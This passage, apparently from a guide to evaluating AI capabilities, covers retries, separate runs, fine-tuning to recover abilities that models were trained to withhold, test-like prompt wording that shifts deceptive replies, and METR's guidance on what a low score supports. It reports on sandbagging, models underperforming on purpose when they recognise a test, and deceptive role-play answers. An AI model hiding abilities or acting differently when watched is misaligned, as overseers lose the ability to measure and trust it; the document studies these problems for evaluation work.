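In the experiments, letting a model submit again raised the share of tasks solved on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it didn't. That feedback is a large hint, and few people asking a hard question could provide it. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

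An evaluator with a fixed budget can also divide it among separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |

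Ten short runs did best on the two benchmarks whose questions are answered without tools, which are the closest to an ordinary zero-shot test. (For this comparison, a HealthBench reply counted as solved if it scored above the median.) The newest models gained less from separate runs, and three of them did slightly better on FrontierMath with one long run.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with fresh attempts over a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one group has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are also 10 to 1 that the larger group contains the best attempt overall, so making ten times as many fresh attempts adds 400 points. All four agent systems kept improving as their runs got longer, but at the largest token budgets each tenfold increase in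 run length added less than 400 points. At those budgets, fresh attempts are a better use of tokens if somebody can pick out the best one.

### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so it can bring out behaviour that no one has found a prompt for. But if an evaluator tries every method on an ordinary model and still gets a low score, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the methods failed to bring it out.

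Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, avoided this problem by testing the methods on models they had trained to withhold an ability. They knew what each model could do, so they could see how much of that ability each method recovered. They built two kinds of model, one of which was designed to make the ability harder to recover, and tried prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

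On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the harder kind. An evaluator relying on prompts would have concluded that this model couldn't write the programs. The difference may arise because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program needs a long run of correct text, but the results don't establish this.

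Combining methods also helped, but Hofstätter and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, because it makes the result of a capability test more trustworthy. The recommendation follows from the programming result, where success with prompts on one type of task didn't guarantee success on another. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model can't know whether prompting will work for the task being tested.

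Earlier work supports them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a withheld ability, even when they covered only part of the subject. Without demonstrations, researchers who could judge the model's answers could often recover the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, though somewhat less reliably. The researchers acknowledge that their models differ from those that fail for ordinary reasons, so neither study shows how often a normal model has abilities that prompts can't reach.

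Fine-tuning carries the risk of teaching the model the skill being tested. Demonstrations that apply the leap-year rule to 1900 would give a model the rule that the date test is supposed to check. Using few demonstrations helps, and so does running the same fine-tuning on a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the demonstrations are teaching the skill. The new score also applies only to the fine-tuned model, and someone who can use only the original may never be able to reach it.

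### Wording that sounds like a test

The earlier sample prompt began "You are taking a general-knowledge test." A model may answer a question differently in a prompt like that than when a customer asks it.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, studied this with 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times in the style of an ordinary user's message. A probe trained on another model's internal activity scored how much each version resembled real use, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one unless the original scored at least as high. Six models then answered both versions, and language models labelled the replies:

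| Reply | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9% | 21% | +12.6 |
| Deceptive | 79% | 54% | −25.5 |
| Refusal | 12% | 25% | +12.8 |

The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 4.1 Opus gave 24 honest replies before the rewriting and 141 after it, while the smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed no significant change.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognising a test, but their published examples suggest a simpler cause. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks what happened, the model plays the part and makes an excuse. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and the model advises honesty. Writing a dishonest character's line and advising a real person are different tasks, so the model could change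 its answer without recognising a test. Even after the rewriting, the probe classed about three quarters of the prompts as test-like. The researchers tried random rewording as a control but report only its effect on the probe's scores, not on honesty.

The study measured honesty and refusal but not capability. Refusals can still lower capability scores, because graders normally give them no marks. If a change of wording raised refusals by 13 percentage points on items the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time, its score would fall by about 8 points with no loss of ability. This is a real concern in tests of hacking or chemistry, but there is little reason to expect it in tests of date arithmetic.

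A model could also do badly on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can look for this by reading the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

For an ordinary capability test, an evaluator can check whether framing matters with a paired comparison, asking each date question once as an exam item and once as a tenant's question about a lease, with the same counting rule, answer format and grader. A difference in accuracy would show that the framing matters, but not why. Until somebody has measured such a difference, the role-play results are no reason to adjust a capability score.

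### What a low score allows an evaluator to claim

In 2024 METR published guidelines on how much effort to make before treating a failure as a limit of the model. It described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by them. They were written for agents and dangerous abilities, but the way they sort failures is useful for simpler tests:

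| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it, even during the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Tries to fix it on the tuning items, and leaves any that remain in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Chooses either treatment during tuning |

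Counting refusals as successes gives a generous score. In the earlier example of 300 date questions, with 189 correct answers and 30 refusals, the score would be 73%, compared with 63% if refusals counted as failures. The generous score makes sense for a dangerous skill, because a determined user may find a way past the refusal. A customer who wants an answer would care more about the 63%.

Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator can stop once the spurious failures are gone and they have seriously tried to fix the five biggest causes of failure. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR doesn't ask for proof that no such way exists, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week.

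A low score therefore supports different claims depending on the work behind it:

| Effort | What the evaluator has done | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Little | One sensible prompt, default settings, one answer per item | "The model scored 12% in this setup" |
| Moderate | Read the failures and repaired the spurious ones, tried several prompts, raised the reasoning effort and budget until the score levelled off, and allowed suitable tools and attempts | "We know of no easy way to raise this score much" |
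| Extensive | Also fine-tuned the model, used the developer's best methods, and had another team try to do better | "People with similar skills and resources are unlikely to get much more from this model at present" |

The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement. If evaluators log everything they tried, as AISI's elicitation protocol requires, readers can decide for themselves which row applies. The programming result in *The Elicitation Game* shows that better prompts alone, including those from an optimiser, don't reach the last row.

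Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. In its later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated its assumption that the company had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. If a developer withholds such a technique, even careful outside work may support only the claim in the middle row. The claim in the last row also needs a date, because people keep finding better methods after a model's release. METR suggests checking later how what the model can do by then compares with what the evaluators had projected.
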